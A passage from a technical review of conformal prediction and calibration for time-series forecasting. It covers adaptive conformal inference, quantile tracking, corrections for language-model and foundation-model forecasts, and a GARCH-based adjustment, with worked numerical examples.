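Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors, like the misses in the Freeciv study, to set the width of its later ranges. This can improve coverage without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues used the method to add a uniform margin to language models' ranges. It guarantees average coverage for any forecasting model, good or bad, but the guarantee fails when the errors change over time. Newer versions try to maintain coverage through market crashes and epidemic waves.

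### Split conformal prediction

The simplest common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Divide the past data into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model on the training set only.
3. Use the model to predict every case in the calibration set, and record the size of each error, ignoring its sign.
4. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest. For a nominal level of 1 − α, take the error in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and call it q. The range for every new case is the forecast ± q.

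With 99 calibration errors and a 90% level, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new error comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The outcome falls inside the range if the new error takes one of the first 90 places, so the coverage is 90%. This holds even for a poor model, because its larger errors produce a larger q.

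The exact form of the condition that the errors come from the same source is called exchangeability, which means that the data would be equally probable in any order. Daily stock returns are not exchangeable because turbulent days cluster. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) explains that a calibration set from a calm period contains small errors, which make q small. The range is then too narrow for the turbulence that follows, even if the forecasts are still centred correctly.

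Stocker and colleagues also simulated a sudden change in the mean. They trained a simple model on 300 steps, calibrated it on the next 300, and then raised the mean by one standard deviation of the noise. The 90% ranges contained only about 84% of the values in the last 300 steps.

Split conformal ranges kept close to 90% coverage in another of their simulations, where volatility varied, but that figure averages calm and turbulent steps together. The ranges had the same width throughout, even though the correct width changed from step to step. The variance at each step was 0.4 plus half the square of the previous value, so the correct 90% range was about ±1.04 after a value of 0 and ±2.55 after a value of 2.

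### The same width for every case

Calibrating on a mixture of calm and turbulent days makes the data more representative but still produces a single q. In the earlier calm-and-turbulent example, q would be about 2.37, which gives the same interval as the fixed forecaster, and that interval is far too narrow on turbulent days. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same problem with a medical example, in which a doctor's 95% ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

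A guarantee that holds in every condition would be better, but no method can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method guarantees 90% coverage at almost every value of the conditions, whatever the distribution of the data, then its ranges must have infinite expected length wherever the conditions vary continuously. This is because past data rarely contain another case with exactly the same conditions. Unless we assume that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes, the outcomes at that exact value could be very different.

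A weaker guarantee might cover every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. Lowering the overall miss rate from α to α × δ achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate could not exceed α. However, this makes the ranges very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do meaningfully better for arbitrary groups.

In the calm-and-turbulent example, guaranteeing 90% coverage for any fifth of days requires an overall miss rate of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The fixed interval that achieves this is ±4.935, so the forecaster has to use the turbulent-day range every day. Its full width of 9.87 is more than twice the responsive forecaster's average of 4.61.

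The theorem rules out guarantees for all possible groups at once, but it allows them for groups chosen in advance. A forecaster who can tell in the morning whether a day will be turbulent could calibrate separately on past calm and turbulent days, and get the right width for each. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) repeats the impossibility result and describes later research as a search for weaker targets of this sort.

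### Adjusting the range after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability and aimed for the right coverage over the long run. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, still takes the width from a ranking of past errors, but it changes the position in the ranking after every outcome. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the miss rate the method aims at on day t. The update is

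αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. In their experiments, α was 0.1 and γ was 0.005. A miss therefore lowers the aimed-at rate by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate settles only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

These steps are small. After one miss, the rate goes from 0.1 to 0.0955, so the range uses the error 90.45% of the way up the ranking instead of 90%. If the errors are normal, that makes the range about 1.3% wider. By contrast, a single error of 4 widened the range by 80% in the earlier GARCH example.

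After 22 misses in a row, the target miss rate is 0.001. The 23rd miss takes it below zero, and the range becomes infinite because no finite range corresponds to a negative miss rate. The range then stays infinite for seven days, since an infinite range always contains the outcome and each hit raises the target by only 0.0005.

Volatile periods rarely produce 23 misses in a row, so the method usually responds more slowly. Suppose the calibration errors all come from calm days, and the standard deviation then triples and stays there. The miss rate the method aims for would take about 50 trading days, on average, to fall to zero, and roughly half of those days would be misses. In practice, the calibration set usually rolls forward to include the new, larger errors, so the ranges widen faster.

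### What the long-run guarantee promises

Adding up the updates over T days gives

αₜ after T days = α₁ + γ × (α × T − number of misses)

The left side can't go below −γ, because an infinite range never misses, or above 1 + γ, because an empty range always does. Rearranging gives Gibbs and Candès's guarantee, which needs no assumptions about the data:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

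With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T. Over 250 days, about one trading year, this is 0.724, so the bound allows coverage anywhere from 18% to 100%. The bound guarantees coverage within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years.

Most of that looseness is in how few misses the bound allows. The lower limit on αₜ alone implies that a year starting with the rate at 0.1 can have at most 46 misses, or at least 82% coverage. If a calm spell has raised the rate to 0.2 before the year starts, the limit is 66 misses, or 74% coverage. Over a month of 21 trading days, even this sharper limit allows every outcome to be a miss.

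The method can also meet its coverage target with useless ranges. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, give the example of a 50% range that alternates between infinite and zero width, which has exactly the right coverage in the long run. They suggest also reporting how much the width changes from one step to the next, which would reveal these swings. A larger γ makes the method react faster to a real change in volatility, but it also makes the swings larger.

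### The stock-volatility experiment

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices. They predicted each day's squared return with a GARCH model, which they refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. For normal returns, a 90% range for the squared return is in effect an upper limit, which gives a 90% range around zero for the return itself.

They measured local coverage, the share of outcomes inside their ranges over a moving 500-day window. With a fixed α, local coverage strayed far from 90%, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive update, it stayed within the variation expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. They show four of the 12 stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

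A 500-day window can hide a very bad month. If all 21 trading days in a month were misses and the miss rate was 10% on the other 479 days, local coverage would still be about 86%. After the bad month, the method's wider ranges would produce extra hits and bring coverage closer to 90%. The experiment therefore shows that coverage recovers within a couple of years, but it doesn't show that the ranges were wide enough when the crisis began.

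The GARCH model also did much of the work. Conformal methods rank past cases by a score, which can be the raw error or something more elaborate. Here the score was

score = |squared return − GARCH forecast| / GARCH forecast

Dividing by the GARCH forecast makes the range for the squared return proportional to that forecast. When the forecast doubles, so does the range, even if the last range contained the outcome. The conformal update only has to correct the GARCH model's errors.

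When Gibbs and Candès used the raw error instead, local coverage swung much further from 90%. Suppose returns are normal and their variance rises to 9 after a long period at 1. Even if GARCH forecasts the 9 perfectly, the raw score still uses a margin of about 1.7 from the calm period. The range for the squared return is then 7.3 to 10.7, which covers about 9% of outcomes. Dividing the error by the forecast gives a range of 0 to 24.4, which covers 90%.

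In a second test, Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 US presidential election, predicting each county's votes for Joe Biden as results arrived from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%. About 3,000 counties reported in sequence, so the adaptive method got far more feedback in one night than a daily stock forecast gets in a year.

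### A step size that tunes itself

The best step size depends on how quickly conditions are changing, which nobody knows in advance. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, a follow-up first released in 2022, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run eight copies of the adaptive method, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, they use pinball loss to score the miss rate each copy aimed for, and shift weight towards the copies that did well recently. Each copy keeps a small minimum weight, so a large step size can regain weight after a long calm period. The final αₜ is the weighted average of the eight copies' values.

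At a step size of 0.128, one miss lowers the target miss rate by 0.115. If a copy's target is 0.1, a single miss therefore pushes it below zero and makes the copy's range infinite. The average across the eight copies moves less.

An older method, AgACI, also runs several step sizes in parallel but gives all past performance similar weight. Gibbs and Candès compared the two methods in a simulation where the mean jumped by small amounts, then large ones, then small ones again. AgACI was slow to raise its step size when the large jumps began and never lowered it after they ended.

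The new method has a guarantee over any stretch of a given length, but it is loose, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory. Over 500 days of unchanging conditions, one term of the bound is at least 0.18, while the expected pinball loss of a perfectly calibrated method is only 0.045.

On the stock data, local coverage stayed close to 90% throughout for all four stocks, with either score. Its deviations from 90% were distributed nearly as they would be if each range had an independent 10% chance of missing. The raw score was the harder test, and the self-tuning step size worked there without requiring the size of the shifts in advance.

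Gibbs and Candès also addressed an objection from Bastani and colleagues, who suspected that adaptive methods get good coverage only by making up for past mistakes. Ranges that are too narrow one week and too wide the next would still give the right coverage on average. To test this, Gibbs and Candès grouped days by the miss rate the method set for each day's range before the outcome was known. If the method were only compensating for past mistakes, coverage would be too high when that rate was low and too low when it was high. Coverage was close to 90% in most groups, which counts against the objection. Grouping days by recent volatility would test more directly whether the ranges widened enough in turbulent markets.

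### COVID-19 case counts

For the COVID-19 test, Gibbs and Candès forecast the seven-day average of confirmed cases in each US county one week ahead, using past case counts and a Facebook survey that asked whether people knew someone locally who was infected. They show results for four large urban counties that went through several waves. With a fixed α, local coverage over 200 days swung widely in some counties and stayed off target in others. The self-tuning method kept coverage near 90%.

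This is good evidence that the method can hit a coverage target through several waves, but poor evidence that its ranges were useful. The score was

score = |forecast − actual count| / |last week's count − actual count|

A score below 1 means that the model beat the forecast that cases would stay the same as last week. The range contains every count whose score would be no higher than a cut-off set from the previous day's scores across counties. An extremely high count is almost equally far from the model's forecast and last week's count, so its score is close to 1. If the cut-off is above 1, the range has no upper limit.

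If last week's count was 100 and the forecast is 120, a cut-off of 0.5 gives a range from about 113 to 140. A cut-off of 1.5 gives a range that contains everything up to 60 and everything from 108 upwards, so it includes a million cases but excludes last week's 100. A hospital planning for the next wave could do little with such a range, even if its coverage was exactly 90%. At a 90% level, the cut-off stays at or below 1 only if the model predicted at least as well as last week's count did in 90% of counties, which is a demanding standard.

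### Moving the width directly

Quantile tracking avoids infinite ranges by adjusting the width itself. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, write the update as

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η × (missₜ − α)

where qₜ is the distance from the forecast to each end of the range and η is the step. At the 90% level, a miss adds 0.9η to that distance and a hit subtracts 0.1η. If no error is ever larger than b, the share of misses after T steps is within (b + η)/(η × T) of the target. With a step of one-tenth of b, this is 11/T, or 4.4 percentage points over 250 days, compared with 72 points for adaptive conformal inference at a step size of 0.005.

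But b has to allow for turbulent periods, and a step that suits calm errors is small compared with turbulent ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent error. If daily errors had a standard deviation of 1 over a few calm years, the largest would be about 3.3, giving a step of 0.33. If the standard deviation then tripled, coverage would fall to 42% and take about 30 days on average to recover to 80%. An error of 6 would nearly double the step and speed up the recovery, but only after it had occurred.

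Their full method adds two components to quantile tracking, modeled on controllers that keep machinery at a set point. One reacts to the running total of excess misses. The other, which they call a scorecaster, is a second model that predicts the likely size of the next error. Unlike the rest of the method, a scorecaster can widen a range before a miss occurs. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines this type of controller with the idea of running several versions in parallel.

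Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. They started from the combined forecast that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. Over ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, that forecast's 80% ranges contained the actual number of deaths in two weeks (20% coverage), while the corrected ranges contained it in seven (70%).

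The scorecaster had access to earlier forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning from forecasting errors in other states, which had their winter waves at about the same time. Rising case counts may also have helped, since infections precede deaths. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, but the researchers report similar improvements for other states. They chose some of the method's constants by rule of thumb.

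Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested the method on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales, where errors followed a daily pattern. The scorecaster learned the pattern and adjusted the ranges in advance. They caution readers to expect gains this large only when the original forecaster is imperfect. Their forecaster was a neural network retrained only once a day, which left regular errors that the scorecaster could predict.

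### Recomputing old errors after a shift

Methods that calibrate on past errors have another problem when the process changes. Even after the model has learned the new pattern, the calibration set still contains errors from when it was using the old one. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026; first released in November 2025) recomputes all the errors in the calibration set each time a new outcome arrives. It replaces each past error with the one the current model would have made on that case if it had learned from all the other recent cases.

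Refitting the model for every past case would be slow, so the paper uses kernel ridge regression, for which a formula gives all these errors from a single fit. The method works only with models that have such a shortcut. It keeps the adaptive update of αₜ, so it keeps the long-run guarantee.

In their simulations, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly at step 251 of 1,000. The table compares the new method with the same regression model without retrospective adjustment. Both used the original adaptive update with a 90% coverage target.

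| Simulated relation | Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Without adjustment | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Linear | With adjustment | 90.5% | 2.89 |
| Curved | Without adjustment | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Curved | With adjustment | 90.3% | 2.13 |

The adjusted ranges were 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the curved one, partly because their coverage was lower. If the errors were normally distributed, lowering coverage from 95.5% to 90.5% would by itself narrow a range by about 17%, roughly half of the improvement in the linear case.

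Without adjustment, the ranges were too wide on average, although the shift at first made them miss too often. Old errors and the response to the early misses kept the ranges wide after the model had adapted. An average over the whole run can therefore make a method look cautious even if its ranges were too narrow just after the shift and too wide later. In Jun and Ohn's plots of local coverage, their method stayed near 90% after the change, while the other methods had trouble doing so.

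They also tested the method on the share price of the insurer AIG, using 3,000 observations on each side of September 15, 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers failed. Coverage remained nearly constant with retrospective adjustment, while it dropped sharply and recovered gradually with the other methods. But the models were predicting the price level, which fell to a small fraction of its earlier value. Forecasting that tomorrow's price will equal today's would have tracked the fall closely, so part of the gain comes from fixing a problem that this simpler forecast doesn't have.

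In all these tests, the main problem was that the forecasts were centred on the wrong values. Retrospective adjustment helps much less when the centre stays right and only the volatility rises. A calm day's error stays small even when it is recomputed with a well-fitted current model, so the calibration set understates current errors until it includes enough turbulent days.

### Correcting language models' ranges

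*CP-LLM*, a 2026 preprint, applies conformal corrections to time-series forecasts from language models without retraining the models. It builds an initial range from repeated forecasts by the same model. It also measures how much the forecasts vary between runs, and how much they change with the model's temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and with the way the numbers are written in the prompt.

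A second stage corrects the range using past outcomes. For stable series, it uses conformalized quantile regression, which moves both ends of each range by a margin learned from earlier misses. For series whose behaviour is changing, it uses adaptive conformal inference. In tests on five public data sets with four language models, the corrections brought coverage substantially closer to the nominal level while keeping the ranges competitively narrow.

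The two stages can respond at different times. If a model's repeated forecasts disagree more when a series becomes erratic, the first stage can widen the range immediately. The adaptive correction in the second stage can only respond after outcomes are known. Better average coverage doesn't show which stage helped, or whether the ranges were wide enough at the start of a turbulent period.

Other methods also use warning signs beyond the record of hits and misses. Stocker and colleagues describe one called SPCI, which predicts the size of the next error from current conditions, so that volatile inputs get wider ranges. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Series Forecasting with Change Points* adds a model that predicts which state the series is in, and reports better adaptation on six synthetic and real data sets. These methods can widen a range before the first miss if they correctly predict volatility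 or a change in state, whereas the conformal feedback itself can widen it only after a miss.

How long an adaptive range takes to adjust depends on how often outcomes arrive. At a step size of 0.005, the 23 consecutive misses that make the range infinite would take about a month of daily stock returns, but nearly six years of quarterly inflation forecasts. A one-off event has no earlier outcomes, so correcting a language model's forecast of it would require using errors from other questions, which may have been easier.

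## Time-series foundation models in volatile periods

Conformal feedback widens a range only after earlier ranges have missed. A time-series foundation model may widen its range sooner, because it takes several hundred recent values of a series as input before forecasting, and those values show whether the series has turned volatile. Developers train these models on large collections of series from many fields, such as retail sales, traffic and electricity. A user can give the model a new series and get quantiles for the coming days without retraining it. Well-known examples include Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM.

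### How the models produce quantiles

Some models output the parameters of a distribution, such as its centre and spread. The original Chronos divides the number line into 4,096 bins and gives each one a probability, much as a language model does for possible next words. Sundial generates many possible futures, from which the user calculates the quantiles. Most recent models, including Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5, output the quantiles directly, usually the nine from 10% to 90%, which makes 80% the widest range available.

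The direct models learn by minimizing pinball loss, which rewards a wider range when recent values show that the next ones will be harder to predict. Unlike GARCH, they have no built-in rule for widening the next range after a large error. They do so only if they learned to during training and that learning carries over to the new series.

### Good calibration on average

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these models with two older methods, ARIMA (a standard statistical model) and N-BEATS (a neural network trained separately for each data set). The six data sets included hourly product reviews, blood glucose readings and monthly patent counts. The paper reports each model's probabilistic calibration error, which is the average gap, across the nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, between a quantile's nominal level and the share of outcomes that fell below it.

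The foundation models were generally better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, with errors mostly close to or below 0.05 (five percentage points). Every method was overconfident on patents, but elsewhere the foundation models' ranges were not consistently too narrow or too wide. Adler and colleagues think this is because pinball loss trains the models to get their quantiles right.

The models did worse when they had to forecast further ahead than they could in one pass. To do so, they used their own forecasts as new data, which made them consistently overconfident. The shorter the period each pass covered, the more overconfident they became.

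These are averages over whole test periods, and Adler and colleagues leave the effect of distribution shift to future research. ARIMA is also a weak baseline here because, in its standard form, the typical size of errors is constant. A comparison with GARCH would show more about volatile periods.

Results for newer models have the same limitation. *$t_0$* (2026) introduces a model whose coverage, pooled over 97 forecasting tasks, was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level at all eleven quantiles tested. The paper notes that a model that ignored recent values and always gave the series' long-run distribution would also pass this test.

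### Errors that cancel in an average

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested 14 models on 55 data sets to find calibration errors that such averages hide. It used four measures of error, each at least as strict as the one before.

In an invented example with equal numbers of outcomes at each horizon, a model's 90% quantile is above 96% of outcomes one day ahead and 84% of outcomes seven days ahead. The pooled share is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. When each horizon is measured separately, the error is six points at both, so the average error is six points.

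The next measure also separates forecasts by the value the model predicted. Suppose the seven-day figure of 84% combines 94% when the predicted quantile is low with 74% when it is high. The errors are then four and 16 points, which average ten. If the one-day error is six points for both low and high predictions, the average over the two horizons is eight. The strictest measure uses only the worse horizon, which gives ten. The same forecasts therefore have an error of zero, six, eight or ten points, depending on how much the errors cancel in each measure.

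For TiRex, one of the best-calibrated models in the study, the four errors averaged 5.0, 8.0, 11.6 and 18.0 points. Part of the increase is an artefact of chance variation in small groups. Simulations with the pattern removed suggest that chance accounts for about half of TiRex's increase from 8.0 to 11.6. Even so, separating forecasts by predicted value revealed a statistically significant extra error in 65% of the model and data set pairs that could be tested.

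Some of the hidden errors were large. Moirai-Small's errors on hourly traffic speeds reached 38 points at particular hours, but they cancelled over the 48 hours it forecast, leaving a pooled error of under one point. When the same model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion in Seattle, 29% of speeds were above its 90% quantile, rather than the expected 10%.

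### What simple recalibration can fix

The researchers also tried to correct the quantiles by relabelling them. If a model's 90% quantile has been above only 82% of past outcomes, the correction relabels it as the 82% quantile and uses a higher value for the 90% quantile. For most series, the researchers learned these labels from the earliest fifth of forecasts and tested them on the rest. On daily Seattle traffic, the correction raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

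Relabelling reduced the average error by horizon in 62% of model and data set pairs. Across all models, it cut the pooled error by 37%, the average error by horizon by 19%, and the error that also separates predicted values by 15%. Smaller cuts on the stricter measures are expected because one set of labels applies to every forecast. In the invented example, moving the 90% quantile outwards would reduce the error seven days ahead but increase it one day ahead. The study proves that no relabelling can bring the average error by horizon below half the amount that pooling had hidden, which is three points in the example.

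The strictest measures separate forecasts by predicted value rather than by volatility, so they can miss a complete failure to widen. The forecaster in the calm-and-turbulent example gives ±2.37 every day, so its predicted quantiles never change and there are no high and low predictions to compare. All four errors are zero for the 5% and 95% quantiles, although the range covers only 57% of outcomes on turbulent days. The measures would reveal such a failure only in series where high or low predictions tend to coincide with turbulence, as they may with pollution peaks.

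### Bike rentals, river flow, electricity and air pollution

Cho and Matteson directly studied how coverage changes over time. They tested small versions of Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0, along with TimesFM 2.5, on four daily series: bike rentals around Washington, the flow of the Colorado River in Utah, electricity demand in New York State, and nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena, California. On each day of the test period, each model used the latest 256 days to forecast the next 16.

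The 80% ranges contained 78% to 82% of bike-rental outcomes, depending on the model and how far ahead it was forecasting. Coverage was similarly close to 80% for Chronos and Moirai on nitrogen dioxide. Average coverage was sometimes much worse in the other cases, falling to 68% for Moirai on river flow at the longest horizons and to 66% for TimesFM on electricity demand.

The dips below 60% in bike-rental coverage, mentioned earlier, followed the seasons. Demand peaks in summer, and the models' errors grew then too, but their ranges didn't widen enough to match. Part of the problem may be that the models received too little history. Their 256-day window covers about eight and a half months, so at the start of June it goes back only to September and includes none of the previous summer. Giving the models two years of data would show whether they can learn the seasonal pattern when their input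 includes it.

Cho and Matteson summarize these swings in a rolling coverage error. They calculate coverage over each window of 100 consecutive forecasts, subtract the nominal level, square the differences, average them over all windows, and take the square root:

rolling coverage error = √(average of (coverage in window − nominal level)²)

A score of 0.08 means coverage in a window is typically about eight percentage points from the target. For forecasts one to four days ahead, the models' own ranges scored between 0.073 and 0.120 on the four series.

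Even a model whose 80% ranges all had exactly the right width would not score zero, because the share of hits in a 100-forecast window varies by chance. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. Chronos's 0.079 on bike rentals is about twice that. Removing the chance part leaves √(0.079² − 0.04²), or about 0.07, so its true coverage varied by roughly seven percentage points around the target.

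The allowance for chance should be larger at longer horizons, where even a perfect forecaster's misses cluster because a surprise on one day affects every 16-day forecast that spans it. For a series that wanders with no tendency to return, perfect 80% ranges would score about 0.06 four days ahead and 0.11 sixteen days ahead. Bike rentals don't wander like that, but the calculation shows why a score that rises with the horizon is poor evidence that calibration gets worse. It is safer to compare methods at the same horizon.

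Rolling coverage error also includes any constant bias in coverage. TimesFM had an error of 0.103 on electricity demand one to four days ahead, but its 80% ranges contained only 72% of outcomes overall, and that eight-point shortfall accounts for nearly 60% of the squared error. Widening every range by the same factor would remove the shortfall without making the ranges any more responsive to changes in volatility.

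A low score doesn't show that ranges widen at the right times either. A regular cycle of infinite and empty ranges, like the one Susmann and colleagues describe, could score zero. The comparison includes neither interval scores, which would have revealed such a cycle, nor coverage by level of volatility. The closest evidence is in *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling*, which seems to be an earlier version of the same work. It states that several models' ranges systematically covered too few outcomes when volatility was high, even though their average coverage was near nominal.

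### Applying GARCH to the model's own spread

Cho and Matteson correct the ranges without changing the model. Their method keeps the model's forecast and the spread it implies, and uses GARCH to estimate how far that spread is currently off:

1. Find the normal distribution, centred on the model's forecast, whose quantiles best match the nine the model gave. Its standard deviation is the model's spread.
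2. Divide each of the last 256 forecast errors by the spread the model gave for that day.
3. Fit a GARCH model to these scaled errors and forecast their current volatility, s.
4. Multiply the model's spread for the new forecast by s, and build the range from that.

If the model's ranges already had the right width every day, the scaled errors would have a constant volatility of 1 and the correction would do nothing. If the errors have recently been twice as large as the model implied, s rises towards 2. The method tries three versions of GARCH, each with a normal distribution and with one that has longer, uneven tails, and uses the combination with the best coverage on the latest fifth of the 256 days.

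The table gives rolling coverage errors for Chronos's 80% ranges for forecasts one to four days ahead. The last column uses a larger step for quantile tracking, from the paper's appendix.

| Series | Chronos's own ranges | With GARCH correction | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | Quantile tracking, larger step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.079 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.085 |
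| River flow | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.149 |
| Electricity demand | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.090 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.065 |

In the main comparison, which leaves out the larger step, the GARCH correction had the lowest error in 34 of the 36 combinations of series, model and horizon. The improvement on bike rentals is the most informative, because overall coverage there was already right and stretching all the ranges equally would not have helped. One to four days ahead, the corrected bike-rental ranges were 6% wider than Chronos's own, and their overall coverage rose from 80% to 82%. On river flow, the corrected ranges were 11% narrower. These widths are medians, so a method whose ranges are narrow on most days and extremely wide on a few would look efficient.

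### One shock through both methods

Suppose a model forecasts bike rentals with a spread of 100 bikes, so its 80% range is the forecast ±128 bikes. Its recent errors have matched that spread, but then one forecast is off by 400 bikes.

The scaled error is 4, the same shock as in the earlier GARCH example, so with the same weights s rises from 1 to 1.8. If the model's own spread stays at 100, the next range is ±231. If the model also raises its spread to 150, the two increases multiply and the range becomes ±347.

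In Cho and Matteson's version of quantile tracking, the step is 5% of the average recent error. For normally distributed errors with a spread of 100 bikes, the average error is about 80, so the step is about 4. A miss widens the range by 80% of a step, from ±128 to ±131, whether the forecast was off by 130 bikes or 400.

If the shock marks a lasting fourfold rise in volatility, the correct range widens from ±128 to ±513. After one day, GARCH has made 27% of that increase, and quantile tracking has made less than 1%. If the shock was a one-off, the correct range is still ±128, and quantile tracking is much closer to it than GARCH, whose range would be too wide for several weeks.

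The theorem covers the lasting rise. For a jump of size J in volatility, it compares how far each method's range is from the correct one, measured from the centre to one end:

GARCH: at most c × [1 − a × (1 − ρ)] × J, plus a term that stays bounded

quantile tracking: at least c × J, minus a term that stays bounded

Here c is the number of standard deviations the range extends on each side of its center (1.28 for an 80% range of a normal distribution), and a is the GARCH weight on the latest shock. The proof assumes that the first squared error after the jump differs from the new variance by at most a share ρ of that variance. As J grows, the bounded terms become negligible, and GARCH is closer because a × (1 − ρ) is above zero.

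With a = 0.15 and ρ = 0.5, GARCH is guaranteed to close only 7.5% of the gap. If errors are normal, the first error meets the condition for this guarantee about a quarter of the time. GARCH typically does better than the guarantee. If the first error equals the new volatility, the GARCH range after a very large jump is about 39% of the correct width.

The theorem also assumes that quantile tracking uses a step that doesn't depend on the size of the jump. But Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step to a tenth of the largest recent error, which does depend on the jump. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) also describes a step that grows with the range of recent errors. Under the one-tenth rule, the error of 400 makes the step 40, and the range widens to ±160, which closes 8% of the gap. GARCH still reacts more strongly in this example, but the theorem doesn't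 cover the comparison, and a larger miss now widens the range more.

### Why the conformal baselines did worse than no correction

In every row of the table, adaptive conformal inference and standard quantile tracking had more uneven coverage than Chronos's own ranges. This seems odd because both methods are designed for changing conditions.

The appendix to Cho and Matteson's paper suggests why. It describes the calibration data for these methods as plain forecast errors, in bikes or cubic feet per second, not errors divided by the model's spread. The methods therefore used only the foundation model's central forecast and replaced the width of its range with a slow-changing width based on the last 256 errors. The GARCH correction instead adjusted the model's own width.

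The comparison therefore mixes two questions, whether to keep the model's own width and how to update it. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow conformal methods to use any measure of how wrong a forecast was, not just the plain error, and in their test on COVID-19 deaths they started from the forecaster's own quantiles. Gibbs and Candès also found much steadier coverage on stocks when they divided errors by a volatility forecast. Quantile tracking on the scaled errors from step 2 would be a fairer baseline and would show how much of the improvement comes from GARCH itself.

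Forecasters often discard the width of the model's own range. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, put split conformal ranges around forecasts from Chronos, Lag-Llama and TimesFM. Because these models need no training on the new series, most of the data can go to calibration. When data were scarce, the resulting ranges were more reliable than those built on conventional models. But in their main results each series gets a single width, so the ranges can't change with volatility, even if the model's own ranges would have.

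The baselines' poor result is also the best evidence here that foundation models adjust their ranges to conditions. On river flow one to four days ahead, the ranges from TimesFM and adaptive conformal inference had the same centre and both covered 81% of outcomes. But TimesFM's median range was 28% narrower, and its rolling coverage error was 0.094, compared with 0.192. It could do this only by giving narrow ranges on easy days and wide ones on hard days. GARCH reduced the error further, to 0.062, which suggests that TimesFM's adjustments were in the right direction but incomplete.

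The step size explains some of the rest. Quantile tracking improved as the step rose from 1% to 5% to 10% of the average recent error, the largest value tried. If errors are normally distributed, even 10% is only about a quarter of the step that the one-tenth rule would give. Adaptive conformal inference also did best in this respect at the largest step tried, 0.01. Since both methods were still improving at their largest steps, the results don't show how well either would do at its best setting.

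Cho and Matteson conclude that neither method consistently approaches the GARCH correction, even at its most favourable step. Their figures support this for bike rentals, river flow and electricity demand. For nitrogen dioxide, however, quantile tracking at the largest step had a lower rolling coverage error than the correction in eight of the nine combinations of model and horizon, even though it does not use the width of the model's range. A larger step can reduce this error partly by making up for past misses, so determining which ranges were better would require interval scores.

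### Long horizons and rare outcomes

The correction helps less at longer horizons because GARCH's volatility forecasts return towards the long-run level, so today's turbulence has less effect on a forecast for two weeks ahead. After the 400-bike shock, the earlier GARCH weights give a range of ±231 for the next day but only ±183 for the sixteenth day, which is much too narrow if the turbulence lasts. Cho and Matteson say that the correction weakens beyond four to eight days. On nitrogen dioxide at nine to 16 days, Chronos's own ranges scored 0.097 and the corrected ones 0.098.

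Rare outcomes are even harder to account for. The models output no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so a 95% range depends on the shape of the distribution that the correction fits. Only about 13 of the 256 errors used for fitting would normally fall outside a 95% range, which is little data for a river that sometimes floods. At nine to 16 days ahead, 12% of outcomes on the Colorado River fell outside the corrected 95% ranges for Chronos, compared with the expected 5%.

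Quantile tracking reached 95% coverage in the same test, with a median range almost four times as wide. The two methods had nearly identical rolling coverage errors, at 0.113 for the GARCH correction and 0.112 for quantile tracking. This is because the score doesn't distinguish ranges that are usually too narrow from ranges whose coverage swings around the right average, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone building a flood barrier.

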